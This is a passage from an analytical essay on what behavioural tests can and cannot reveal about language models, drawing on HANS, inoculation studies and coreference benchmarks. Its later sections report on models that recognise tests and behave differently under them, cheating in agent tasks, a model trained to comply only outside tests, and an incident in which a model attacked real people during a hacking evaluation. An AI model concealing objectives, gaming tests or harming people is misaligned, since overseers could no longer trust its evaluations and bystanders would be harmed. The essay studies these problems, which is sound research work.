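The overlap pairs are the most informative, because only the overlap shortcut, the broadest, predicts failure on them. A model that fails only the constituent pairs probably has the constituent shortcut. If a model fails all the pairs, the overlap shortcut is enough to explain the results, so the constituent failures are not evidence of a separate constituent shortcut. This must be true of DA, which has no information about word order.

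BERT failed 84% of the overlap pairs, so the overlap shortcut is the best candidate of the three. But it doesn't fit exactly, because a model that always followed the shortcut would score zero on every template where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and BERT's scores on those templates varied. It was right 39% of the time on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and never right when the subject and object were swapped. When the first sentence began with a clause such as "If the doctor resigned", BERT was right about half the time on pairs testing whether that clause had to be true, and never right on pairs testing whether the rest of the sentence had to be true.

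BERT also did better on constituent pairs than on subsequence pairs, which none of the three shortcuts predicts. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence pairs may just be harder, or that BERT had learned a broad shortcut with exceptions. The second suggestion can fit almost any scores because it doesn't specify the exceptions, so it would need its own predictions before it could count as an explanation.

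### Different scores from the same training

Even if BERT did use word overlap, the reason would still be unclear. The training data may have contained too few examples where word overlap gives the wrong answer, or the model's design may have prevented it from learning a better method. Chance in training may also have been the cause, and a test of a single trained model can't detect that.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run began with the same pretrained model and used the same data. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the small final layer that chooses the label. These are the accuracies (%), and the HANS rows cover only pairs where the overlap shortcut is wrong:

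| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| All HANS overlap pairs | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Extra phrase, as in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Passive sentences | 0 | 1 | 4 |

On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI examples. Nobody could have predicted from this how differently the runs would behave on HANS. Some runs would have seemed to support the claim that "BERT can't tell subject from object", while others would have cast doubt on it.

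All 100 runs shared the same design, pretraining and data, so these factors alone can't explain why one run scored 5% and another 55%. They are much more likely to explain the failures on passives, which hardly varied across runs.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful runs as using syntax and the others as using something close to an unordered bag of words. It cites evidence that the weights of the two groups lie in separate regions of low training error, which suggests that small random differences early in training can determine which strategy a model learns.

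### Retraining as a test of the cause

A tester who can train the model can test a supposed cause by changing it, without examining the model's internal activity. If the training data are at fault, adding examples that contradict the shortcut should remove the failures, but if the model can't represent the necessary distinction, more examples shouldn't help.

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, but not taken from it, to the MNLI training data. BERT then scored 100% in all six groups of HANS pairs and ESIM scored at least 99%, but DA reached only 26% on the overlap pairs where the shortcut is wrong. DA's design ignores word order, so no amount of data could teach it to distinguish "The doctor saw the lawyer" from "The lawyer saw the doctor". Its low score is therefore evidence that the retraining test can correctly identify a model's limits.

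The result is more ambiguous for BERT and ESIM, since they may have memorised the templates, so the researchers retrained the models without some of them. BERT did well on the omitted sentences that began with adverbs such as "probably" and "certainly". But when the researchers left out the passive examples whose second sentence follows from the first, BERT's accuracy on them dropped from 100% to zero. The training data still contained passive examples whose second sentence does not follow, so BERT may have learned that nothing follows from a passive, which would mean the repair had replaced one shortcut with another.

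Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned retraining into a general procedure that needs far fewer examples. They took a trained model that did well on an ordinary test and badly on a harder "challenge" set, trained it a little further on a small sample from the challenge set, and measured both scores again on examples it had not seen. They distinguish three results:

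| After the small dose | Suggested cause | Challenge sets with this result |
|---|---|---|
| The challenge score rises to about the level of the ordinary score, which stays high | A gap in the original training data | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither score changes much | A limit of the model | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| The ordinary score falls | A conflict between the two datasets | Numerical reasoning, Adversarial SQuAD |

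In 2019, newer models were already overtaking the ones tested, which included ESIM and DA. On the sets for word overlap and negation, training on 100 examples closed more than 90% of ESIM's performance gap. That is less than 0.03% of the number of pairs in MNLI, so the models are unlikely to have acquired a major new ability. But each of these challenge sets adds the same phrase to every example, such as "and false is not true" in the negation set. A model can recover its old score by learning to ignore the phrase, and may still handle real negation badly. The result is evidence that a gap in the training data caused these particular failures, but it doesn't show that the models already had the capability each set is named after.

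The numerical set shows why the score on ordinary examples matters. ESIM closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, too few to learn arithmetic from. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules solve over 80% of the set. For instance, 35% of its examples have "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those are labelled "neutral". Adversarial SQuAD has a similar flaw. It adds a misleading sentence to the end of every reading passage, so a model can do better by ignoring the last sentence. In both cases, learning the rule lowered performance on ordinary examples.

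When neither score changes, the model may have a limit, but it may also have been trained on too few examples, or a different way of training might have worked. On the length set, ESIM started only 2.5 points below its ordinary score, so there was little room for improvement. The procedure is also uninformative when nearly all the examples have the same label, because the model can learn to give that answer every time.

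*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) later applied inoculation to RoBERTa models that judged statements about the contents of a table. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved scores on the altered tests but lowered them on the original ones. A tester who had measured only the altered tests would have concluded that the repair had worked.

### Predictions stated in advance

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used retraining to compare two explanations of BERT's failures on HANS. The first was that BERT's pretraining had left out some necessary information about syntax. The second, which they called a "missed connection", was that BERT had this information but had not learned from MNLI to use it for inference.

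Training BERT on a few more examples could help distinguish the two explanations. If BERT has missed a connection, a few examples of one construction should be enough to improve its answers on others too. If it lacks the information, it will need many examples and will have to learn each construction separately.

The researchers took sentences from MNLI and swapped subject and object. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", labelled as not following from the original. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training data and trained the model 15 times with each amount. With the largest amount, accuracy on the HANS overlap pairs where the shortcut is wrong rose from 28% to 73%. That is well above the best of the 100 runs without the added pairs, so random variation between runs can't explain the gain. Accuracy on MNLI stayed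 at 84%.

Accuracy also improved on constructions that were not in the added pairs, rising from 33% to 83% on sentences with relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on sentences with an extra phrase such as "behind the manager". Adding randomly shuffled sentences with random labels produced no improvement, so disturbing the word order was not enough. These results favour a missed connection as the cause of the failures.

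Accuracy on passives, by contrast, reached only 13% after the subject–object swaps, and 1% when the added pairs were themselves passives. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT may lack the information needed for passives. The earlier HANS experiment fits that view, because BERT learned passives when the training data included about a thousand examples of each kind.

However, part of the gain on the other constructions may have come from BERT answering "it does not follow" more often. Its accuracy on the overlap pairs where the second sentence does follow fell to about the same level as on the pairs where it does not. If both were near 73%, the average over the two kinds rose from about 62% to 73%, a real improvement, but much smaller than the rise from 28% to 73% on the pairs where the second sentence does not follow.

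In 2026, Renduchintala and Bhatia added rare constructions to the training text of small GPT-2 models. The gains they found are better evidence that rarity caused the low scores than any correlation between rarity and failure would be.

### Whether repairs reach untested capabilities

If a repair works only on the kind of example used in training, the model has probably just learned something about those examples. The diagnosis is more likely to have found a real cause if the repair also improves performance on related inputs that the tester held out.

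Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, tested this with CheckList. They trained BERT on ordinary data together with CheckList cases for three tasks, and held back parts of the checklist. In some runs they left out a single behaviour, such as the handling of negated praise. In others they left out a whole capability, such as negation, or one of the three types of test. Their score combines the pass rate on the checklist with performance on ordinary data, and is low if either is low:

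| What the model is tested on | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist, after ordinary training only | 72.9 | 74.7 | 67.6 |
| New cases of behaviours in the training data | 94.2 | 94.0 | 91.4 |
| Behaviours left out of training | 91.0 | 77.9 | 66.5 |
| Capabilities left out of training | 80.1 | 72.6 | 64.4 |
| Types of test left out of training | 71.8 | 75.2 | 63.1 |

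A developer who trained on half of a checklist and tested on the other half would see the large gains in the second row. For duplicate questions and reading, most of those gains disappear when the test covers behaviours that were not in the training data. In reading, these omitted behaviours scored slightly worse than with no repair. Gains carried over much better for sentiment, where even omitted capabilities improved by about seven points.

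When the final stage of training used only the checklist, BERT's rate of exactly correct answers on SQuAD, a standard reading test, dropped from 84.6% to 3.8%. With ordinary examples mixed in, the rate was 85.5%. BERT needed retraining, but current models often receive instructions in a prompt. *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) adapts the procedure to them by describing only some of the desired behaviours in the prompt and testing the others.

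Edited examples have a similar problem. Counterfactually augmented data are contrast sets used for training, in the hope that the model will notice what actually determines the answer. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, sorted such edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples from SNLI. The columns give the accuracy (%) on different types of edit:

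| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed | Number words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 | 74.4 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 | 69.9 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 | 66.3 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 | 71.3 |

Training on insertions helped with insertions but lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Repeated runs varied by several points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Results were better on BoolQ, where training on replaced words improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested, though by less than two points on negation.

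Joshi and He illustrate how the harm could arise. If an editor always changes the verb, as in "eating" to "drinking", the model can learn that only verbs matter. It then misses a change from "two children" to "three children", which it might have detected without the edited data. Joshi and He also derive the effect in a simple linear model, in which genuine features of the input determine the label and others tend to accompany it. When editors change only some of the genuine features, the rest stay the same while the label changes, so they look as irrelevant as the accidental ones. Under the linear model's assumptions, incomplete editing is worse than no editing whenever the edited features carry less than (1 + √13) / 6, or about 77%, of the genuine signal.

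Crowd workers' edits can even strengthen the shortcuts they are meant to remove. Joshi and He found that the edited SNLI data worsened the biases towards word overlap and negation. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that training on edited data had no advantage over training on the same amount of ordinary data, and sometimes made models less robust on challenge examples. It concludes that such edits are still valuable for testing. That seems right, since an edit that exposes one fault is useful in a test even if it would be poor training data on its own.

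### Whether tests of one capability agree

A diagnosis such as "this model is poor at resolving pronouns" should hold up on any good test of pronouns. Researchers often assume more than this, namely that a model which does well on especially difficult examples will do well on ordinary ones too. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, write the assumption down so that they can test it. For any two systems A and B:

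if A beats B on the challenge set, then A beats B on ordinary examples

The challenge sets contain Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences such as "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset" and "Jim comforted Kevin because he was so upset". Changing the verb changes who "he" refers to, and grammar alone doesn't show which person is meant. The ordinary examples are pronouns from news, novels, conversations and other existing text. In each example, the system chooses which of two people or things the pronoun refers to.

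They compared Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, with Maverick, a much smaller system trained specifically to find which expressions refer to the same thing. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, reports these accuracies (%):

| Dataset | Kind of text | Llama 3.1 70B | Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
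| WSC 273 | Winograd schemas | 82 | 71 |
| OntoGUM | Existing text of many kinds | 84 | 90 |
| PreCo | English exams | 88 | 94 |

A tester who used only the Winograd schemas would conclude that Llama was better at pronouns, the opposite of what the other two sets suggest. The same reversal appeared across most of the 11 datasets in the study. Combining the systems gave 84% on the schemas and 95% on PreCo, higher than either system alone, so each must have solved some examples that the other got wrong. Porada and Cheung conclude that tests of one phenomenon draw on "distinct, but overlapping, capabilities".

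Porada then tested whether Llama was weak on existing text because it failed to use gender and number, which often show who a pronoun refers to in such text. Winograd schemas deliberately exclude these clues. If this explanation were right, stating the clues in the prompt, for example by writing that the grammatical gender of "Jim" is male, should help. On one dataset, accuracy went from 86% to 87% when the prompt gave the gender and to 85% when it gave the number. When the prompt gave the correct answer in the same format, accuracy rose to 99%, so Llama could use such statements. These results count against the explanation but don't rule it out, because using a stated gender takes one more step than copying a stated answer.

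Tests may also disagree because they define the capability differently. Some datasets link two mentions of "trees" in general as referring to the same thing, and others don't. Porada trained the same system, LingMess, once on OntoNotes, which usually leaves such mentions unlinked, and once on PreCo, which links them. On PreCo's test, the OntoNotes version scored 12.0 out of 100 for general mentions, and the PreCo version scored 70.5. For phrases such as "I" and "his little girl" in "I will always be his little girl", they scored 0.8 and 63.7. A tester could easily report that the OntoNotes version can't handle these expressions, when its low scores largely reflect the definition used in its training data.

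The four kinds of expression that Porada singled out make up about a third of PreCo's annotated mentions, so they can greatly affect the overall score. Before attributing failures to the model, a tester can check for a difference in definitions by breaking the score down by kind of expression and comparing how each dataset defines the task.

Explaining a rise in scores requires the same care. Researchers had credited several years of progress on this task to better system designs, but the newer systems also used stronger pretrained language models. When Porada gave the old and new designs the same pretrained model, a design from about five years earlier came within one point of the latest ones and did better on unfamiliar kinds of text.

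## What behaviour alone cannot establish about mechanism

A tester can only compare explanations for a model's behaviour that somebody has thought of, and can at best show that the model behaves as if one of them were true. This does not establish the mechanism, for three reasons. A model can pass a test without having the intended capability. Its answers to the tested inputs do not settle how it will respond to others. Even a list of its answers to every possible input would not show how it computes them.

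### Passing without the capability

Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning they can reveal a model's faults but can't confirm that it has none. The same limit applies to ordinary test sets, adversarial examples and challenge sets. Every contrast set is incomplete because nobody can label every input close to an example. Gardner and colleagues treat the result on a contrast set as an upper bound on how well the model handles inputs close to the original example, since more edits may uncover new faults but can't remove the ones already found.

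A clean record does limit how often a model can be failing. Suppose it fails on a share *p* of cases and the cases are independent. The chance that it passes *n* cases in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 cases without a failure only about once in twenty attempts (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A tester who sees no failures in 300 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. For *n* cases without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases. A limit of 1% may not be low enough, since a service that classifies a million such sentences a day could still get 10,000 of them wrong.

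The limit applies only to inputs like those tested. If the 300 cases are a random sample of negated sentences from hotel reviews, they don't measure how the model handles sarcasm or negation in contracts. The limit also assumes that the cases are independent. If the results for 300 fillings of one template have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as two independent tests, and passing two tests is compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%.

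A low failure rate also does not show how the model gets its answers. The simple rules that Vázquez Martínez's group wrote for BLiMP were right every time on fourteen paradigms, although none of them amounts to knowing English grammar.

### Agreement that ends where the test ends

Suppose one program adds numbers digit by digit, carrying where necessary, and another looks up the answer in a table of all the sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999. The programs give the same answer for all one million entries in the table, so no test within that range can tell them apart. A test outside it, such as 1,000 + 1, would distinguish them because only the first program could answer.

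*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that a safety test cannot distinguish two possible models that behave identically in all the tested interactions, even if they behave differently elsewhere. The proof assumes that the tester sees only a finite set of interactions and that a model's behaviour may depend on signs that it is being tested.

The last assumption already contains most of this conclusion. The lookup table satisfies that assumption without recognising a test. The theorem therefore doesn't show how common such pairs of models are, but it does show that a perfect score can't by itself establish what a model will do in other situations. Anyone who expects the good behaviour to continue needs a further reason, such as knowledge of how developers trained the model. Santos-Grueiro doesn't present the theorem as a reason to abandon behavioural tests.

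In a small simulation from the same paper, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and has to avoid lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always surround the bridge. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When the guardrails were there only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. Another 100,000 runs of the original test would not have exposed the second agent's shortcut, but a few runs without guardrails probably would have.

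Santos-Grueiro also built a language model with this kind of split behaviour. He trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to answer "refuse" when an opening instruction indicated a test and "comply" when it indicated real use. The model followed the rule on every new prompt. This proves that such a model can exist, but he trained the split in deliberately and used an obvious signal.

The signal also depended on exact wording. When Santos-Grueiro paraphrased the opening instructions, the model gave no valid answer in about two thirds of 2,880 cases. It answered "refuse" in 959 of the other 960, whether the instruction indicated a test or real use. With paraphrased test instructions, it never answered "comply", so its failures there were all invalid answers. These counts don't support his interpretation of the fall in correct answers, from about 100% to 15.9%, as a sign that the model often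 chose a different policy from the one it showed under the original test instruction.

### The same answers from different computations

Testing more inputs would expose the lookup table, but some differences in mechanism never appear in the answers. Insertion sort takes one item at a time and inserts it among those already sorted. Merge sort divides the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. For any list of numbers, both return the same sorted list.

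How much a tester can learn about mechanism from behaviour depends partly on what the tester records. Insertion sort and merge sort produce the same sorted list, but for 1,000 numbers in random order, insertion sort needs about 250,000 comparisons and merge sort fewer than 10,000. A tester who timed them could therefore tell them apart, unless somebody had slowed merge sort down to match.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme version of the lookup table, a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation as well as a person can. Its programmers have written out every conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. At each turn, the machine finds a conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. Block argued that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers and that the machine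 has none. If he is right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what the answers are.

Such a machine could not be built in practice. Even if each word of a 100-word exchange had only ten sensible continuations, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ exchanges, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block replied that the machine only needs to be possible in principle to refute a definition of intelligence as the ability to give sensible answers.

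A table of sums for numbers of up to ten digits would have 10²⁰ entries, but a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds only about 10¹² bits. If such a model correctly adds ten-digit numbers chosen at random, it must be computing at least part of each answer rather than looking it up whole. Its correct answers don't show which method it uses. It could carry from right to left, as schoolchildren do, or add all the columns separately and deal with the carries afterwards.

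A current dispute about models of the human mind concerns the same gap between behaviour and mechanism. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than ten million decisions that people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices well, and its developers propose it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that a model trained to match people's choices will match them whether or not it works as people do. They compared Centaur, which was trained this way, with other language models on the two-step task, an experiment on how people learn from rewards when one choice leads to another. The other models had no special training for the task and received only information about its structure, but they came close to Centaur's fit, and some of the differences were not statistically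 significant.

That result shows that a close fit on this task is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because systems with different training can achieve it. It does not show that Centaur works differently from people, or that the rival models are equally good in general.

### Failing with the capability

Mistakes are also ambiguous, because both people and models can know a rule and still fail to apply it. Chomsky made this distinction between competence and performance central to linguistics in the 1960s. Most English speakers stumble over "The cheese the rat the cat chased ate was old", though with time and a pencil they can work out that the cat chased the rat, the rat ate the cheese and the cheese was old. They know the grammatical rule, but using it twice in one sentence overloads their memory.

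Researchers who study animals have the same problem. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, cite the primatologist Frans de Waal's warning against treating a lack of evidence as evidence of absence. In one of de Waal's examples, elephants did not use sticks to reach food. An elephant has to hold a stick in the trunk it also needs for smelling the food. When researchers supplied a sturdy box, an elephant moved it under the food and stood on it.

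A language model's test results can depend on how it is tested as well as on what it can do. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, note that models' answers can change with the wording and layout of a prompt, that some models tend to say yes, and that others write an explanation when they should pick an option. A program that expects a single letter will mark the explanation wrong even if it contains the right answer. Scoring a model by the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, instead of asking it for an answer, can also change its result.

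A single failure shows that a model can get this kind of input wrong, but not that it lacks the capability. Attributing the failure to the test also requires evidence. For example, if a bias towards one answer letter caused the failure, accuracy should recover when the tester averages over both orders of the options.

Removing a difficulty from a test can also supply part of the answer. If a model fails on negation and the tester adds the instruction "remember that *not* reverses the meaning", a better score might mean that the model could already handle negation and needed a reminder, or that the instruction supplied a missing step. Testing with an unrelated instruction of the same length would not separate these explanations, because it contains neither the reminder nor the step. Clarifying the question's format is safer, because it makes the task easier without explaining negation.

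None of this matters much to a company that only wants its hotel reviews sorted correctly. It needs the model to perform well under the conditions in which the company uses it. If a competence appears only with a different prompt, that is useful mainly as a reason to try another prompt.

### When errors narrow the candidates

Psychologists have usually had to work from behaviour, and they have still learned a good deal about how people think. Systematic errors are often more informative than correct answers. Suppose a child gives these answers:

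| Problem | Child's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 52 − 37 | 25 | 15 |
| 81 − 46 | 45 | 35 |
| 58 − 23 | 35 | 35 |

The child seems to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top. This explains both errors and the correct answer, and it predicts that the child will say that 94 − 58 is 44. Careless slips would hardly ever produce this pattern. If the child gives the predicted answer on several new problems, the teacher has good evidence about the child's procedure from the answers alone.

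The same approach can work for a language model when rival explanations predict different answers, as HANS showed, at least roughly, for word overlap. The errors also need to be specific enough that they would rarely occur by chance. Errors cannot distinguish between explanations that differ only in ways that never affect the output.

Testing inputs beyond the range seen in training is useful for the same reason. A model that adds four-digit numbers correctly after seeing only three-digit examples can't be relying on a table of those examples. If it fails only when a carry passes through several columns, the likely problem is carrying. But outsiders rarely know what was in a commercial model's training data, so they can't be sure which inputs are new.

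Shah and colleagues argue that a good overall match between a model and people is not enough to support a claim about mechanism, because the model can still fail on the few conditions designed to separate two theories. They also recommend comparing several models that differ in design, size or training. A single model that reproduces a human pattern shows only that such a model can do so. If the pattern disappears when researchers remove one feature of a model's design, they have evidence that the feature matters.

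Response times are another source of evidence in psychology. People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together, so 8 and 9 are harder to compare than 2 and 9. This is one reason psychologists think people represent numbers along something like a line. Researchers have found similar patterns in language models by measuring how far apart the numbers are in the models' internal representations.

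Shah and colleagues urge caution in using the length of a model's written reasoning as a substitute for response time, because length can reflect stylistic habit or formatting instructions. The written reasoning can also misrepresent what led to the answer. A pattern in its length therefore needs the same checks as a pattern in the answers.

Even when this kind of inference succeeds, it gives only an outline of the procedure. The subtraction answers show which digits the child subtracts from which, but not how the child remembers or retrieves the differences. Similarly, a set of errors may show that a model ignores word order without showing which part of the network loses that information.

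### Claims about safety

People disagree most about behavioural evidence when the aim is to show that a model lacks a dangerous property. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examine 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents. They argue that many of these rely on behavioural tests to support claims that such tests can't establish.

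They accept that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present and can set limits on bias or on sensitivity to specified changes. They do not think these tests can show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive, because a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one. They would add evidence from inside the model, though they think the available methods are not yet mature enough to rule out hidden objectives or deception.

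The better a model conceals a hidden objective, the less evidence a clean test record provides that it has none. Suppose a model with a hidden objective would reveal it in 1% of tests. It would then pass 300 independent tests only about 5% of the time, whereas a model with no such objective would always pass. The likelihood ratio is about 20 in favour of no hidden objective. If the model would never reveal the objective in a test, the ratio is 1 and the 300 passes are no evidence. Seth and Sankarapu are therefore right that behavioural tests can't verify the absence of a perfectly concealed objective, but passing many tests can make a poorly concealed one much less likely.

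Cherep and colleagues argue for more behavioural testing, particularly of agents, which take many actions to reach a goal. They complain that most evaluations record only whether the agent succeeded. They imagine two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Anyone who watched the negotiations would see the difference, but it wouldn't show in the results.

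In one robotics study, researchers restricted a controller to switching its motors fully on or fully off, and it scored as well as ordinary controllers on standard simulated tasks. The score did not reflect the damage that such abrupt movements could do to a physical robot. In another study, a simple controller that ignored its sensors was competitive with learned controllers. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse, while the simple one kept working.

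These two positions are more compatible than their titles make them sound. Cherep and colleagues want testers to record more of what a system does and to vary its surroundings, and they regard research on model internals as complementary. Watching each step would catch the negotiator who makes threats, but not one who intends to make threats and never does so while anyone is watching, the case that worries Seth and Sankarapu.

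### What closed models rule out

How much a tester can conclude also depends on access to the model. Michaelov and colleagues sort research aims by the access they require:

| Aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a behaviour is possible | Enough | Enough |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version stays fixed | Enough |
| Compare models | Only if testers can also separate the model from the rest of the product | Enough |
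| Explain behaviour from inputs and outputs | Only if testers also get missing information, such as probabilities | Enough |
| Examine the mechanism directly | Not enough | Sometimes enough; may also need training data or code |

Each condition in the middle column adds to those above it, and Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that fully meets even the first. For example, if an open-weight model adds ten-digit numbers with no other software attached, the tester can rule out a lookup table, but a commercial product that does the same may be using a calculator.

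Providers also withdraw old models. Both versions of GPT-3.5 in the well-known comparison of prime-number answers are gone, so nobody can repeat the test or use them to test a new explanation. Open weights solve this problem as long as somebody keeps a copy, but "enough" in the fourth row means only that the access is adequate. Matching answers still wouldn't establish a shared mechanism, because two models could produce them by different methods, as the two sorting programs do.

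### Models that recognise tests

All the tests described so far depend on a model treating a test input much as it would treat the same request in ordinary use, which has become harder to take for granted. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. Test recognition is part of the problem, since one recent model often considered the possibility that it was being tested.

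A model can recognise a test and still behave as usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this "evaluation invariance" and criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its Claude Mythos 5.2 model recognises tests without estimating how much this recognition changes the model's behaviour. Recognition makes test results misleading only if it changes behaviour.

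In work at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

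Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the agents were told. Telling them only that it was a test made no significant difference, but stating the correct objective raised success rates substantially, and stating a wrong one lowered them. This is good evidence that beliefs about a test's purpose can affect the results, but weaker evidence that such beliefs caused the original gap, because stating the correct objective also tells the agent what to pay attention to. That could help even if the agent had formed no beliefs about a test.

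*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment that found a large effect in the more familiar direction, towards less cheating. Models were given a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of runs. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single task. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's, because the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures.

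One remedy is to make tests hard to distinguish from real use. A model can only behave differently in tests if something in its input differs. Santos-Grueiro gives a limit on the difference:

largest difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 · I)

Here *I* is the amount of information, measured with natural logarithms, that the input carries about whether it comes from a test. The left-hand side is the largest possible gap between the probability of a behaviour in tests and its probability in use. Suppose tests and real use are equally common, and the inputs contain a single clue that is right 55% of the time about which one they come from. Then *I* is about 0.005, and the gap can be at most about 10 percentage points. If there is no clue, the gap must be zero.

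In practice, nobody knows *I* for a real test, because a model may notice clues that people miss. But the formula supports the approach in OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which builds its tests from real conversations with an earlier model, after removing identifying details. This approach should also help with coverage, since the inputs resemble what users write, but it can't include situations that have not come up yet.

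A bad result can still matter if the model thought the situation was not real. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

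## Comparing behavioural diagnoses with evidence from inside the model

Researchers with an open-weight model can check a behavioural diagnosis by examining how the model computes its answers, which they can't learn from the answers alone. The two main methods are probes, which read information from the model's internal activity, and interventions, which change that activity, or the weights that produce it, and measure the effect on the output.

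### Probes and interventions

A transformer processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Components called attention heads copy information from one token to another, so the activations for a verb can include facts about its subject.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. To test whether the model represents a subject's grammatical number, a researcher collects activations from many sentences, labels each "singular" or "plural", and trains the probe to predict the label. If the probe predicts correctly on new sentences, the activations contain information about number, but the model may not use it. For example, its activations for "The keys to the cabinet" could record that "keys" is plural even if the model chose the verb to match "cabinet", the nearest noun.

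An intervention tests whether the information affects the output. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one sentence and saves the activations of one component, such as an attention head. The researcher then runs the model on a second sentence, replacing that component's activations with the saved ones. If the output moves towards the answer for the first sentence, the component carried information that influences the answer.

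Minimal pairs are good inputs for this. If two sentences differed in many ways, the patch would carry all the differences at once, and nobody could tell which of them moved the output. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, use openings such as "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked". The first can end there, because "who" is the object of "liked". The second still needs an object, such as "her". For pairs like this, their measure comes down to a change in log odds:

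effect = log(odds of a full stop over "her" before the patch) − log(the same odds after it)

Suppose that in the "who" sentence the model gives the full stop a probability of 0.4 and "her" 0.1, and a patch from the "that" sentence swaps the two probabilities. The odds of the full stop against "her" fall from 4 to 1/4, so the effect is log 16, about 2.8. Patching a component that plays no part in the choice would have an effect of zero.

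### Whether probe results predict minimal-pair accuracy

If models use the grammatical structure that probes find, models with better probe results should also do better on minimal pairs. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe on about 40,000 parsed sentences to recover which word depends on which. One, the structural probe, transforms the activations so that the distance between two words matches the number of links between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. The researchers then applied the probes to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP and compared the results with each model's accuracy on the pairs.

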